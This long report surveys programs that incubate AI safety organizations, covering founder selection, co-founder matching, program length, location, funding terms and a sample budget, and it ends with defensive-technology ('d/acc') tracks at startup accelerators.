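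Better recruitment can help as much as better tests. In the last row of the table, 15% of the 200 applicants are strong instead of 5%, and about half of those selected by the original test alone are strong. BlueDot recruits from its own courses and pays $2,000 for each referral it accepts. Recruiting through people a program already knows will tend to bring in applicants who resemble them, which makes it harder to find capable outsiders.

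### Work trials and references

A work trial shows how people behave when a plan changes or a partner disagrees, while interviewers can only ask about it. The joint projects in Catalyze's pilot served as work trials. Near the end, participants decided whether to continue with a co-founder, and staff decided whether the pair should go on to London. The work-trial row in the table assumes that a trial passes 90% of the strong founders who reach it and 20% of the weak ones. A program would have to run trials well to achieve those rates, but the row shows why a stage that loses few strong founders is more useful than another demanding filter.

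A trial can help a program judge potential founders, but early impressions can mislead. BlueDot brought seven people to its office in 2025 for its first round, and wrote that by the first day staff could see that none of them would start something together. It decided to use interviews and writing samples in future, and to recruit more people who already had a co-founder. Yet it soon gave £50,000 to Exona, a startup from that group that works out how to price the risks of AI models, and which then raised more money.

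Trials take time that many good candidates do not have. Someone with a demanding job can perhaps take a week off for BlueDot's program, but few can spend two months on Catalyze's without resigning. A small first grant can serve as a longer trial, because it pays the founder while the funder watches their progress. Coefficient Giving's pre-seed grants last nine to 18 months, and founders who make good progress can apply for more after three months.

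References cover a longer period than any trial. A former colleague may know whether the applicant kept good staff, finished dull work and admitted mistakes. Since applicants choose people who like them, a program should request a reference from someone who worked under the applicant and ask that person specific questions, such as when the applicant last dropped a plan because of evidence.

Because AI safety is a small field, a referee, an interviewer and a funder may all have formed their opinion of an applicant from the same two or three people, so one person's dislike can count several times. An applicant from outside the field may have excellent references that nobody at the program knows how to weigh.

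Programs could find out which of these methods work by keeping the scores from every stage and checking three years later what both accepted and rejected applicants had done. When Catalyze was hiring someone to find founders, it wanted that person to track how well its selection performed. With 10 or 20 participants in a cohort, a single program would take many years to get a clear answer, so several programs would need to ask similar questions and pool their results.

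## Matching co-founders

A program that has chosen good founders still has to find out which of them can work together. It can admit strangers and have them try working with each other, or admit pairs who already know each other. Strangers have more potential co-founders to choose from, but they need weeks to learn what former colleagues may already know about each other.

### Four ways of matching

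Entrepreneur First, now called Entrepreneurs First, runs a twelve-week, in-person program where participants look for co-founders and ideas, starting with a residential weekend. Teams that pass the firm's investment committee then spend another twelve weeks in San Francisco. The firm tells applicants that 80% of participants find a co-founder within eight weeks. That figure measures only pairing up, and people form and drop trial teams quickly, so someone counted in the 80% may be looking again a week later.

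In *Entrepreneur First London*, gregario described a hectic search for a co-founder, with a cohort of about 80 people and some 45 one-to-one coffees in the first 15 working days. Staff met each participant for 15 minutes a week and could often tell that a pairing would fail before the pair could. After nearly finding a co-founder twice, gregario finished the program without one.

Ambitious Impact controls the process more tightly. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *How It Works*, participants spend the first five of the program's eight weeks choosing a co-founder and a charity idea. They work in pairs on short projects, such as a budget or a cost-effectiveness estimate, and at first each participant works with everyone else. Each week they tell staff which people and ideas they prefer, and staff consider this when assigning the next projects. Staff then recommend teams, and each pair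 spends the last three weeks on its proposal.

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Incubation Program* reports 42 of these projects, which in a cohort of 16 would be enough for each participant to do nearly three with every possible partner. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Opportunity to start a high-impact nonprofit*, staff also scored the projects in the 2022 round, so they had seen participants' work before advising on pairs.

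Coefficient Giving reports that roughly 85% of participants get funding for their first year. Donors fund about 95% of the proposals they receive, so perhaps nine in ten participants submit one, though the two figures may cover different rounds. Charity Entrepreneurship gives participants who don't start a charity three more months of stipend and help finding a job, which makes it easier to turn down a co-founder they have doubts about.

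Catalyze Impact's pilot tested pairs for longer. They did joint projects in November and December, then had a further test in January while they started building their organizations in London. In its proposal, Catalyze aimed for at least three in five participants to find a co-founder and still be working with them four months after the program. Its later summary of results did not give the share who did.

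Seven of the eleven organizations from Catalyze Impact's pilot listed a single founder in *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations*, and at least three listed two or more. Some of the seven founders were still looking for co-founders. Jacques Thibodeau, for example, wanted $400,000 to pay for three technical co-founders. He later joined Ronak Mehta in Coordinal Research, which went through two co-founder splits.

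BlueDot's participants now usually arrive with a possible co-founder. The two spend five days in San Francisco studying a threat from AI, trying out responses and calling experts. At the end they can pitch for up to $200,000, which BlueDot can pay within two weeks. Neither has to quit their job first, and inviting a friend for a week is a much smaller request than asking them to start an organization.

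None of the four programs appears to publish how many of its pairs are still together a year later.

The programs also differ in how much they let participants choose. *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams* (Boss, Dahlander and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment on the effects of such choice in a startup course. Among the 939 students, teams did better when they could choose either their teammates or their idea, but the benefit disappeared when they could choose both (ESMT Berlin, *Entrepreneurs perform better if able to choose ideas OR team members*, 2021). A member of the research team suggested, as one possible reason, that people who know each other too well get distracted by socializing (Association of MBAs, *Entrepreneurs perform better if able to choose their ideas OR team members*).

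BlueDot's pairs choose both their partners and their ideas, while Ambitious Impact's participants usually choose from a short list of ideas. The experiment gives some support for using a short list. It gives weaker support for assigning partners, because students can tolerate an assigned teammate until the end of term, but co-founders may have to work together for years.

### What a trial should reveal

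Working pace is the easiest thing for potential co-founders to observe in each other, especially on a tight timetable. In the schedule planned in BlueDot's *Announcing incubator week v2*, participants would call leading experts by Tuesday evening and pitch on Friday. After a week like that, a pair should know whether one of them prefers to send out rough drafts while the other wants more time to think.

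Disagreements about strategy can stay hidden longer. In one of gregario's near-misses, the two people liked each other but could not agree on a problem worth solving. Co-founders in AI safety may agree on the problem and still disagree about the remedy. For example, one may expect companies to adopt a safety tool voluntarily, while the other thinks only a law would make them. They could separately write down how their first year's work would eventually reduce the risk, and compare the results.

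In gregario's other near-miss, both people could build the product but neither wanted to sell it. Pairing a researcher with a generalist, as Catalyze did, helps avoid this, but the two still have to decide who is in charge when one had the idea and the other runs the organization. A trial should therefore include some dull or awkward work, such as preparing a budget or asking a stranger for money, to see who does it.

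Joint projects reveal little about a partner's finances or ability to relocate, so prospective co-founders have to ask each other about both. One may be able to live on savings for a year while the other has a mortgage. A pair that met online may discover too late that one of them cannot move, and some programs require attendance in person. Constellation, for example, expects its residents to be in Berkeley at least three days a week on average.

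Willingness to shut down the organization is the hardest thing to test in a co-founder, because nothing has failed yet. One founder of an AI incident service might want to stop after six months if no company cooperates, while the other would continue for two years. They should find this out before they apply for a grant. Pairs in Ambitious Impact's February 2027 round will face a milder version of this difficulty, since they start with a problem and may have to abandon several solutions together.

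Five days is probably enough to learn how fast a partner works and how they argue, but not how they behave after a month of rejections. Former colleagues may already know that about each other, but friends who have never worked together may not. Such friends may also find it harder than strangers would to discuss salaries.

### What to settle in writing

Charity Entrepreneurship's participants draft a founders' agreement as one of their joint projects, when they can still choose someone else. Any pair should be able to answer these questions before taking money:

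- Who makes the final decision when we disagree, and does that depend on the subject?
- How much of a company does each of us own, or who sits on a nonprofit's board?
- What salary does each of us need, and how long could we work without one?
- Where will we live, and how many days a week will each of us work?
- Which customers or funders would we turn down?
- What result, by what date, would make us close?
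- If one of us leaves, how much notice do they give, and what do they keep?
- Who owns the code, data and research that each of us brought or produced?
- What happens to a grant if one of the people it was meant for leaves?

In a company, the usual protection against an early departure is vesting, which means founders earn their shares over time. Suppose two founders each have half the shares and earn them evenly over four years. If one leaves after a year, that person keeps an eighth of the company instead of half. Walker (2026), in *Cofounder Breakup Rates May Be Slightly Declining*, considers vesting essential and notes that some investors would like it to last six years.

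A nonprofit has no shares, so control of the board matters more. If the two founders are its only directors, they can deadlock, and a third director whom both trust can prevent this. Grants normally belong to the organization or its fiscal sponsor, so a departing founder cannot simply take half the money. A funder that backed one particular founder may want to reconsider if that founder leaves, and the pair should ask about this before accepting the grant. Code written before the organization existed may belong to the founder who wrote it or to that founder's former employer, so the organization needs a written transfer.

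### Does a founder need a co-founder?

Many startup investors think a company should have more than one founder. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, put having a single founder first in a list of mistakes that kill startups. Howell and Bingham (2019), in *Solo vs. Co*, give the usual reasons for having co-founders, who bring skills, money and contacts, divide the work and share the emotional strain. They also note that most venture capitalists are reluctant to fund a company with only one founder, which makes it harder for solo founders to succeed even if the investors are wrong.

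Greenberg and Mollick (2020), in *Sole Survivors*, found surprisingly little research behind this belief. They surveyed people who had raised money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and analyzed about 3,500 ventures that had become formal organizations. The percentages below come from their simplest model, which does not adjust for other differences between the ventures. The rows do not add to 100% because a few ventures had merged or been bought.

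| Founders | Still running as a company | Still running as a nonprofit, artistic or other project | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 24% | 8% |
| Two | 47% | 33% | 18% |
| Three or more | 46% | 36% | 17% |

The gap remained after Greenberg and Mollick adjusted for industry, experience, the amount raised and other factors. Compared with teams of three or more, solo founders had about 2.6 times the odds of still running a company and 54% lower odds of having stopped. They also earned more than pairs and about as much as larger teams.

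This does not mean a typical founder would do better alone. Everyone in the sample had already raised money, so the survey missed solo founders who never got that far. On average, only about a quarter of a venture's founders worked on it full-time, and one person can keep a small side business going for years. Founders also chose whether to team up, and those who worked alone may have been unusually capable. For this reason, Greenberg and Mollick call their study descriptive.

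Later research on startups from Y Combinator and Crunchbase, a database of companies, did find that solo founders were at a disadvantage, though a smaller one if they had broad or deep experience. This is compatible with the Kickstarter results if Kickstarter mostly attracts projects that one competent person can manage, while Y Combinator selects companies that need to grow very fast.

Founding teams risk breaking up. Walker examined 18,920 US startups with two original founders and outside funding, using data from Carta, a company that manages share ownership records. Among those founded in 2017, 25.6% had lost a co-founder by the fourth year. Departures peaked around 2020 to 2022 and have since fallen slightly. *Cofounder Departure Rates by Year After Founding* (Walker, 2025) found that departures in a similar group of companies were most common in the first three years. Both samples leave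 out teams that split before raising any money, so the true rate for new pairs is probably higher. But some departures are friendly, and a company can survive one.

Charity Entrepreneurship lists six ways a new charity can fail, and the second is having the wrong co-founder or partners. It has watched many co-founder pairs closely but has few solo founders to compare them with.

The evidence from companies applies only partly to nonprofits. Solo founders in the Kickstarter survey had 42% lower odds of running a nonprofit or artistic project than larger teams, but Greenberg and Mollick interpret this to mean that solo founders start fewer such projects, not that more of their projects fail. Sales figures are also a poor measure of an organization funded by grants. The evidence on co-founders splitting up probably applies better, because founders of both kinds work under pressure with uncertain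 pay. Nonprofit founders have no shares to fight over, but they also have less reason to stay because they lose no shares by leaving.

Requiring a co-founder therefore seems too strict. Someone with broad experience and enough money to hire should probably start alone if the only available partner is doubtful. A researcher who has never managed anyone, or a manager who knows little about AI risk, needs a colleague with the missing skills, but that person could be an early employee.

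Some programs accept solo founders. Constellation considers them on the same terms as teams, although most of its applicants already have a co-founder. BlueDot occasionally makes exceptions for outstanding solo applicants, who skip the test of working together. Catalyze's pilot supported several solo founders to the end. Outside AI safety, Ambitious Impact has said that it might let a specialist found an organization alone, depending on who applies.

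### Matching in a small field

In October 2026 Dewi Erwan of BlueDot estimated that two to three thousand people were working full-time on making AI go well. Only some of them want to start an organization, and many already know each other from the same offices and fellowships. BlueDot tells applicants without a co-founder that they have probably already met the right person, but it also has a matching database.

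A program's own cohort is much smaller. Catalyze originally hoped for at least eight researchers and eight entrepreneurs. If every team needs one of each, a participant has eight possible partners. Suppose half of them would live in the same city, and a quarter of those want to work on the same problem. That leaves one person, and the two may not get along. Under the same assumptions, a cohort of 80 would leave five. When Catalyze considered cutting its cohort from 20 to 16 to save money, one drawback it expected was that a smaller share of participants would find a co-founder.

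A failed match in a small field can also damage someone's reputation. A former partner may later review their grant application or give a reference to their next employer. People may stay in a poor partnership for this reason, or avoid trying one with someone they will keep meeting. Programs can make it easier to end a partnership by giving every trial an end date, asking for preferences in private and not announcing pairs early. Ambitious Impact's rotation also helps, since everyone changes partners and nobody has to explain why. BlueDot's pairs have no one to switch to and may have a friendship to protect, so staff should talk to each partner alone before they pitch for money.

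## Designing a program for AI safety founders

After choosing founders and settling who will work together, a program's staff have to decide how long the program will run, where to hold it, what to teach and whether to give the founders money. The five programs made for AI safety differ on nearly all of these choices, partly because they take people at different stages.

### The five programs in late 2026

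In early December 2026, none of the five seemed to be taking applications for a scheduled cohort.

Catalyze Impact ran its pilot online and then in London in the winter of 2024–25. It offered participants office hours with mentors, and a stipend if they asked for one. Catalyze planned to run several programs a year from 2026, each aimed at a particular gap in the field. By March 2026 it was offering founders individual help, and it has no cohort open now.

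*Founder Toolkit*, a directory of resources for founders, lists Seldon Lab's accelerator as a 12-week program in San Francisco for pre-seed companies. The second batch ended with a demo day for six teams on 16 April 2026, and Seldon does not seem to have announced a third. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security* mentions investments of up to $500,000 per startup, but an AI wrote that listing, so applicants should check the terms with Seldon.

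BlueDot has quickly changed the location and grant size of its Incubator Week. It held the 2025 rounds in London and advertised another there with a deadline of 26 May 2026, but it now holds the week in San Francisco. Its first grant, in 2025, was £50,000, and the maximum grant is now $200,000. In late November, BlueDot had not set a date for the next round.

Constellation's Founders Residency starts in January 2027, and applications closed on 15 November. The residency lasts six months, compared with four for Constellation's earlier incubator, and asks participants to come in three days a week instead of two. It has a fixed start date, whereas the incubator admitted founders at any time. Each organization can bring up to four people, while the incubator was only for founders.

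The newest program is Surplus, an incubator for software startups that serve the public. Manifund organized it with Mox, which provides the San Francisco office. Austin (2026) announced in *Surplus* that the first cohort would run from 27 July to 16 October. There doesn't seem to have been a second cohort yet.

| | Catalyze pilot | Seldon Lab | Incubator Week | Founders Residency | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
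| Stage on entry | No organization yet | Young company | Possible co-founders; idea optional | Tested idea, usually a team | Before or soon after founding |
| Length | About 3 months | 12 weeks | 5 days | 6 months | 12 weeks |
| Place | Online, then London | San Francisco | San Francisco | Berkeley | San Francisco |
| Cohort | 11 organizations | 6 teams in batch 2 | 7 people in the first round | 3–6 teams | About 10 founders |
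| Money | Stipend on request | Up to $500,000 | Grant of up to $200,000 for successful pitches | None | $100,000 |
| Equity | No published stake | Yes; share not published | None | None | About 5% |
| Legal form | Either | Companies | Either | Either | Companies preferred |
| At the end | Introductions to donors and investors | Demo day | Pitch to BlueDot | Teams move to their own space | Demo day |
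| Early December 2026 | No open cohort | Batch 2 finished in April | Next date not set | Applications closed | First cohort due to have finished in October |

Founders should check a program's own page before making plans. One community list, *AI safety and entrepreneurship*, still includes Constellation's old incubator and Ambitious Impact's discontinued Founding to Give.

### A week or six months

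A founder gives up very little by joining a short program. BlueDot suggests participants keep their employers informed and consider leaving their jobs only when they have good reason to believe founding would do more good.

Five days give staff little to judge, though. Participants in BlueDot's first round wrote six documents, each pairing a problem with a possible solution, on subjects such as data center security and crisis simulations. Such documents show how people reason, but nobody has time to test the proposals before the week ends. The decision to grant $200,000 at that point therefore depends mostly on how staff judge the founders.

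Constellation designed its six-month residency for founders who know what they want to build but have few staff and no structure. It argues that people still exploring ideas already have plenty of support, and that established organizations can rely on their reputation and contacts. Six months is long enough to hire someone and find out whether they do the job well. Two founders who stay for the full six months put in a year of work between them, although they would probably have worked on the same organization anyway.

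Programs of about three months are meant to cover both exploring and building. Catalyze considered a two-month version to save money but worried that participants would have too little time to prepare for their first fundraising round, which it thought would especially put off senior people with mortgages and families. Its pilot included three months of activity, but with less time in London than the two months it had first proposed.

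The short and long programs work better in sequence than as alternatives. A pair could use a week to decide whether to try, test the idea with a small grant, and move to Berkeley only if the test went well. Constellation expects many applicants to have tested their plans in other programs. The weakness of this route is that a residency may not be starting when a pair is ready for one. A pair ready in December 2026 would have just missed the only residency with a published start date, and would have to continue alone or find another program.

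### Teaching or free time

People who have never run an organization need to learn skills like budgeting, hiring and fundraising. Catalyze's original plan put most of the teaching into a first month of online workshops, with sessions on theories of change, managing research, raising money and finding good researchers to hire. The joint assignments were meant to improve participants' proposals as well as test partnerships. Having founders work on their own proposals is a sensible way to teach them, because even a pair that learns little from a workshop leaves with part of a plan.

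*Why experienced founders should still consider incubators* argues for teaching people who already know the material. Its author had written a book that such a program uses and still expected a refresher to help, because people forget to apply practices they know. The author also valued working with several partners, since a regular partner may quietly make up for a founder's weaknesses. This benefit comes more from joint projects than from lectures.

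Constellation has no curriculum. Each team has a Residency Partner, a Constellation staff member who knows the organization and helps with decisions and introductions. Teams with different plans have different problems, so a lecture on hiring would probably bore a team that needs a lawyer. Free time is still hard to protect, though. In the sample day Constellation gives applicants, the founder has a coffee, a one-on-one meeting, a lunch talk and a walk before starting to build at 2 p.m. Some of those conversations may be worth more than the lost hours, but founders who find it hard to say no could easily spend six months meeting people instead of building.

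Surplus chose something in between, scheduling two weeks for ideas and co-founder matching, then ten weeks of mentoring with weekly office hours and dinners with visiting founders. Austin also answered the newer objection that AI now makes software so easy to build that nobody needs an incubator. He said that a good product also needs taste, design and distribution, and that joining a program commits a founder to working on one thing. The second reason will probably hold for longer because it does not depend on what AI can do.

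About a month of structured work, followed by help on request, seems right for a first-time founder with no fixed plan. Staff can drop the structured month for teams that already have users or employees.

### One theme or several

Seldon's interests within AI security and assurance range from formal verification and controls on computing power to insurance. Most of its companies will still sell to large organizations that build or use AI, so its staff can reuse what they know from one company to the next. Seldon's founders reported helping companies from the first batch find business models, deal with investors and re-register as public benefit corporations. A program that also admitted a training charity and a policy institute would need three sets of advisers.

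A theme also makes it easier for staff to notice a bad idea, as the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project concluded. But companies in a themed cohort may compete for the same few customers, and if the staff have misjudged the field, every team suffers. A narrow theme also shrinks the pool of applicants, which matters a lot when only a few thousand people work in AI safety.

Surplus limited itself mainly to software, but for a broad range of purposes. It wanted tools that help people reason and coordinate, websites that explain important ideas to the public, and platforms for the AI safety community, such as job boards. Most of these founders would need similar help with design and finding users. But judging whether a fact-checking service does any good takes very different expertise from judging a website that explains AI risk.

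Constellation lets applicants choose their subject. It gives examples, such as independent oversight of AI developers and checks on AI used by governments, but expects most strong applications to be for something else. This is feasible because specialists in many areas already work in its building. A small program without specialists nearby should probably pick one theme per cohort and change it for the next, much as Catalyze planned to do.

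### Berkeley, London and everywhere else

Constellation bases its case for Berkeley on the idea of clusters from economic geography. Organizations that work near each other can share staff and facilities, and find new employees and funders more easily. People also pick up unwritten knowledge, such as which experiments failed or what a funder really worries about. Each new organization makes the place more useful for the next, as happened with companies in Silicon Valley. More than 25 organizations work in Constellation's building, alongside visiting researchers, funders and people from AI companies and governments.

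The argument is plausible, but Constellation has a stake in it and offers no measurements of AI safety organizations that moved to Berkeley. The effect of moving would also be hard to measure, since ambitious founders are more likely to move there.

London has a smaller cluster around the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office. Catalyze ran the London part of its pilot with help from LISA's staff, and BlueDot held its 2025 incubator weeks in its own London office, near Apollo Research and other safety organizations. London gives founders many of the same advantages and is a more convenient base for anyone who needs to meet British or European officials. But the programs have been moving to the San Francisco Bay Area. Four of the five now run there, and in autumn 2025 Catalyze strongly preferred to hire staff there and planned a US office.

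After the online phase of Catalyze's program, 66% of participants rated their time as at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. After the in-person phase in London, 85% did. This is weak evidence for meeting in person, because the people who went to London had already decided to continue and were by then working on their own organizations.

Meeting in person is expensive. In Catalyze's original budget, London accommodation, office space, lunches and participants' travel made up about 42% of the cost before the reserve for unexpected expenses. Founders who live elsewhere may also have to leave a partner or a home behind, and foreigners need a visa.

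- Constellation can probably sponsor a small number of visas, but some of those founders may have to start late.
- Surplus offered to support founders on J-1 visas, a US category for exchange visitors, through Mox.
- Seldon may be able to help, depending on the founder's circumstances.

The timetables make this worse. Surplus opened applications on 12 June, aimed to decide by 1 July and planned to start on 27 July. Constellation sends acceptances in early December for a program that begins on 11 January. A single person who already lives in California can start that soon, but a manager in Warsaw with a three-month notice period cannot.

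Bringing founders to a few hubs also has a downside for the field. Funders want more AI safety work in neglected countries, and people who live in those countries are often the best placed to do it. A founder who hopes to advise officials in Seoul may not gain from spending half a year in Berkeley. And if most new organizations start in two or three buildings, their founders may come to share mistaken assumptions.

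A shorter visit would provide some of the benefit. An AI safety program could work mostly online, as Ambitious Impact does, and schedule the visit for when a team most needs to meet funders or hire. Companies that sell to the big AI developers have more reason to stay in the Bay Area.

### Shares, a grant or neither

Surplus offered each startup $100,000 through a SAFE with a $2 million cap, which would convert into about 5% of the company before dilution by later investors. If one startup sold for $20 million with that 5% undiluted, the sale would repay ten such investments. Equity can therefore pay for future cohorts, while a program funded by donations cannot count on having money for them. Owning equity also gives staff a reason to keep helping startups after the program ends.

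Austin goes further in arguing for companies. He thinks customers tell a company fairly quickly whether its product is useful, and that the chance to get rich attracts better staff. He also points out that companies can still benefit from philanthropic money, because foundations can buy their services and invest in them. Surplus would consider a grant for a committed nonprofit but promised to try to talk its founders out of being one. One reader asked how this would work, because about half of the examples in the announcement were nonprofits or close to it. The question is fair, since a website that explains AI risk to the public may be very useful even if nobody will pay for it.

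A program that holds shares will also tend to prefer founders whose companies can grow large. Seldon says its second batch could fail in several ways, and that one of the most likely is companies drifting away from the most important safety problems. It says it works with founders on governance to prevent this.

Grants let founders choose the legal form that suits the work, which BlueDot expects to be a nonprofit in many cases. Grants may also draw in people who would not otherwise try. EA Funds, which launched the Transformative AI Fund in 2026 to make small early grants, argues that the number of would-be founders depends partly on how costly it is to try. It thinks a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. The drawback is that a program that awards grants also has to judge the participants it teaches. Participants who hope to receive $200,000 later in the week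 have a reason to hide their doubts.

Constellation avoids this by giving no money and taking no shares. Because its staff don't decide a team's funding, the team should find it easier to discuss problems with them candidly. Constellation can introduce unfunded teams to donors who make grants of $250,000 or more, and residents may also take part in Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind. But even with free desks, founders with neither savings nor a grant can hardly afford to live in Berkeley for six months.

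A program for people without an organization should at least pay a stipend. If it also makes larger grants, someone other than the founders' coach should decide who gets them.

### How many founders to admit

The right size for a program depends mostly on whether participants still need a cofounder. Catalyze's participants did, so it planned for up to 20. Seldon and Constellation mostly admit existing teams, so they lose little by taking fewer than ten.

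Teams in small cohorts get more of the staff's attention. Seldon worried that it might have too few people to help its second batch as much as its first, and that strong founders would take jobs at AI companies, leaving too few to make a strong batch. A program short of strong founders can leave places empty, which is easier if it has not promised its donors a certain cohort size. Filling those places with weaker teams would take staff time and might lower the standard that the better teams set for themselves.

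Founders also benefit from peers, and can feel lonely in a cohort of two or three teams. At Constellation, the people working nearby partly solve this, and BlueDot can introduce founders to alumni of earlier rounds. A new program has neither at first, so five or six teams is probably a reasonable start, provided that most arrive with a co-founder.

### A plan for a small program

Suppose an organization wants to run one eight-month program in London, with three months of activity for founders. It picks a single theme in which founders can get user feedback within weeks, such as services for auditing AI systems and reporting incidents. It admits six pairs who already know each other, because a dozen strangers would have too few partners to choose from. The pairs first work part-time online for a month while keeping their jobs. Up to four pairs then go to London for two months.

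Two full-time staff and one half-time organizer should be enough. A program lead plans the work, coaches the teams and tracks results. A talent lead finds and assesses founders, then helps the teams hire once the program begins. Catalyze advertised both posts in 2025 with roughly this division of work. The organizer handles travel, rooms and payments.

| Month | Work | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|
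| 1–2 | Recruit pairs, sign up advisers, ask a funder to commit money for first grants | Postpone if there are fewer than four promising pairs |
| 3 | Interviews, references and a short exercise | Admit up to six pairs |
| 4 | Part-time joint work online | Invite up to four pairs to London |
| 5–6 | Full-time building, weekly coaching, meetings with users | Make up to three grants |
| 7–8 | Help with hiring and fundraising; staff write up the results | Release or withhold the second half of each grant |

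Catalyze's 2023 budget is a useful model because it lists the cost of each item, but its staff pay and stipends are too low. Catalyze budgeted $139,000 for four full-time staff over eight months, or about $52,000 a year each, and later advertised salaries of $75,000 to $150,000. Its stipend was less than half of what Ambitious Impact now pays. The small program below budgets $9,000 for each month of full-time staff work, and pays participants $2,500 for the part-time month and $5,000 for each month in London. Most of the other figures are Catalyze's costs scaled down to fewer people, without adjusting for inflation since 2023.

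| Budget line | Catalyze's plan, 20 people | Small program, 12 people then 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff salaries | $139,000 | $180,000 |
| Stipends | $146,000 | $110,000 |
| Pay for one pair that stops in London | – | $20,000 |
| Accommodation | $149,000 | $60,000 |
| Office and venues | $41,000 | $20,000 |
| Participants' travel | $24,000 | $10,000 |
| Staff travel and administration | $20,000 | $20,000 |
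| Lunches | $18,000 | $7,000 |
| Guest teachers and outside reviewers | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Reserve of 15% | $83,000 | $68,000 |
| **Total before grants** | **$635,000** | **$520,000** |
| First grants, three at $100,000 | – | $300,000 |

The small program costs about $43,000 per person admitted, compared with about $32,000 in Catalyze's plan. Staff pay is the main reason, and a second round with the same team would spread some of the setup cost. Anyone with less money should shorten the stay in London before cutting the stipends. Catalyze had raised only about $130,000 by spring 2024 and prepared an adjusted version of its program, so founders of similar programs should decide in advance on the smallest version worth running.

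The program cannot close someone else's organization, but it can withdraw its money and tell the founders plainly why. It should tell a pair to stop at any of these points:

- **After the online month**, if either founder says in private that they would rather not continue together, or if the pair has not spoken to the organizations already working on the problem.
- **After four weeks in London**, if no intended user has agreed to do anything that takes effort, such as sharing records or joining a trial. The pair can have two weeks to try a different plan.
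- **Before the first grant**, if an outside reviewer thinks an existing organization would do the work better, or sees a serious risk of harm that the founders cannot reduce.
- **Two months after the first grant**, if the warning signs that the founders wrote down before receiving it have appeared. The program then keeps the second $50,000.

The coach should not make these decisions alone, because anyone who has spent weeks helping a team will find it hard to end its funding. The outside reviewer should see the team's evidence without the coach's recommendation.

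Founders who stop in London should get two more months of stipend and help finding work. The budget covers this for one pair, and if more pairs stop, the grants they would have received can pay for it. Staff can be wrong about a team, so they should give the founders their reasons in writing and leave them free to take the idea to another funder.

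## Defensive-technology and safety tracks at startup accelerators

Founders whose idea could become a company can also join a general startup accelerator or a venture capital firm's program. Some of these investors have opened tracks for AI safety or for defensive technology, a wider category that includes vaccines and cybersecurity. How useful the tracks are for AI safety depends on whether customers will pay for work that reduces serious risks.

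### Two versions of one idea

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in an essay, *My techno-optimism*, in November 2023. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agreed with technology enthusiasts that technology has improved life enormously and that delaying it does harm. But he thought the pursuit of profit would not automatically produce the technologies people most need, and that AI could cause human extinction.

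The "d" in d/acc can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. "Differential" means that people should speed up some technologies more than others. Buterin's main claim is that some technologies make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and that freer societies, such as Switzerland, tend to develop where defense is easy. He also wanted defenses that work without giving a small group power over everyone else. *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025) lists signs of progress from the first year, including open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and the notes that users add to misleading social media posts.

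Matt Clifford, co-founder of the investor Entrepreneurs First, had helped the UK government set up its AI Safety Institute and negotiate its 2023 AI summit. In May 2024 he recommended Buterin's essay and announced a cohort for "def/acc", meaning technology that protects people from the biggest threats, including pandemics, cybercrime, nuclear war and powerful AI. He said people can respond to a dangerous technology by banning or regulating it, or by building something that protects against it.

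Clifford's definition leaves out decentralization. He was interested, among other things, in what tools governments will need against terrorists with much better hacking abilities. A company that helped a government monitor everyone's messages might fit def/acc, but Buterin would probably object, because he thinks a central authority with that much control often becomes a danger itself.

### Which technologies favor defenders?

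Clifford called better defensive technology close to a free lunch, but investors first have to work out which technologies are defensive. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, expected this to be very tricky. Many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. A group can also kill people by withholding a vaccine, even though the vaccine is not a weapon. Investors can ask of any company what an attacker could do with its product.

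Pathogen detection is the clearest case. Buterin imagined a city in 2042 where wastewater monitoring catches most outbreaks early and a pocket sensor can detect a new virus in the air the day after scientists sequence it. An attacker would gain little from the sensor, except a way to check whether a new virus could escape detection. Closely related products can be riskier. Red Queen Bio plans to map the biological threats that AI makes possible and prepare treatments in advance, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity*. That map would be valuable to an attacker, so the company has to guard it well.

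Secure hardware protects whoever owns it. A device that keeps thieves from copying a model's weights is defensive if the owner is a careful developer, but a government could use the same device to hide a surveillance system from inspectors. Secure hardware probably still does more good than harm while theft is a serious danger, especially if it lets outsiders verify what the owner is doing.

Automated bug-finding is harder to classify as defensive because attackers and defenders want the same information. Hacktron, a startup founded by competitive hackers, sells continuous testing to software teams and has raised $2.9 million in pre-seed funding, according to Cambridge Enterprise. Its customers can fix a flaw as soon as they learn of it, but attackers could use a similar tool effectively against hospitals and small firms that take months to install updates. Bug-finding therefore favors defenders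 only when they fix flaws quickly, so a company that also sells fixes has a better claim to be defensive.

Autonomous weapons are the hardest to justify as def/acc, although some shoot down missiles or drones. An interceptor can protect an invading army as well as a city. Buterin worried that robot soldiers would remove an important check on dictators, who currently need people willing to fight for them. He also thought militaries were the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI. Clifford was more favorable to military technology and gave missile defense as an example of a shield. Yet in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses, partly because a country that feels safe behind a shield may be more willing to strike first.

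Even a reliable way of sorting technologies would leave two problems. First, Nielsen pointed out that some future technology might be easy to make, able to destroy civilization and impossible to defend against. The only protection would then be for nobody to learn how to make it. Second, defensive companies might not have time to grow. Buterin reported that the most compelling objection to his first essay came from people in AI safety, who thought there might be only three years until general AI and another three until superintelligence. On that timeline, governments would also have to slow the dangerous work down. In response, Buterin discussed which regulations he could support, including legal liability for people who cause harm with AI.

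More than two years after the first d/acc essay, Owocki and Schmachtenberger wrote in *The d/acc Ecosystem* (2026) that d/acc still needed money and a way to identify which technologies reduce harm. An accelerator with a defensive theme has to make that judgement itself, usually when it chooses founders.

### The tracks and their terms

Entrepreneurs First ran its def/acc track in London from September 2024, and Clifford led it personally. The firm normally accepts only individuals, but for this track he also planned to take a very small number of existing teams, which would receive the investment at the start instead of after 12 weeks. Advisers included a co-founder of Anthropic and a former chair of the UK's Vaccine Taskforce. Microsoft offered each of the cohort's startups up to $350,000 in cloud computing credits, which are far more useful to a company that trains models than to one that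 makes air filters.

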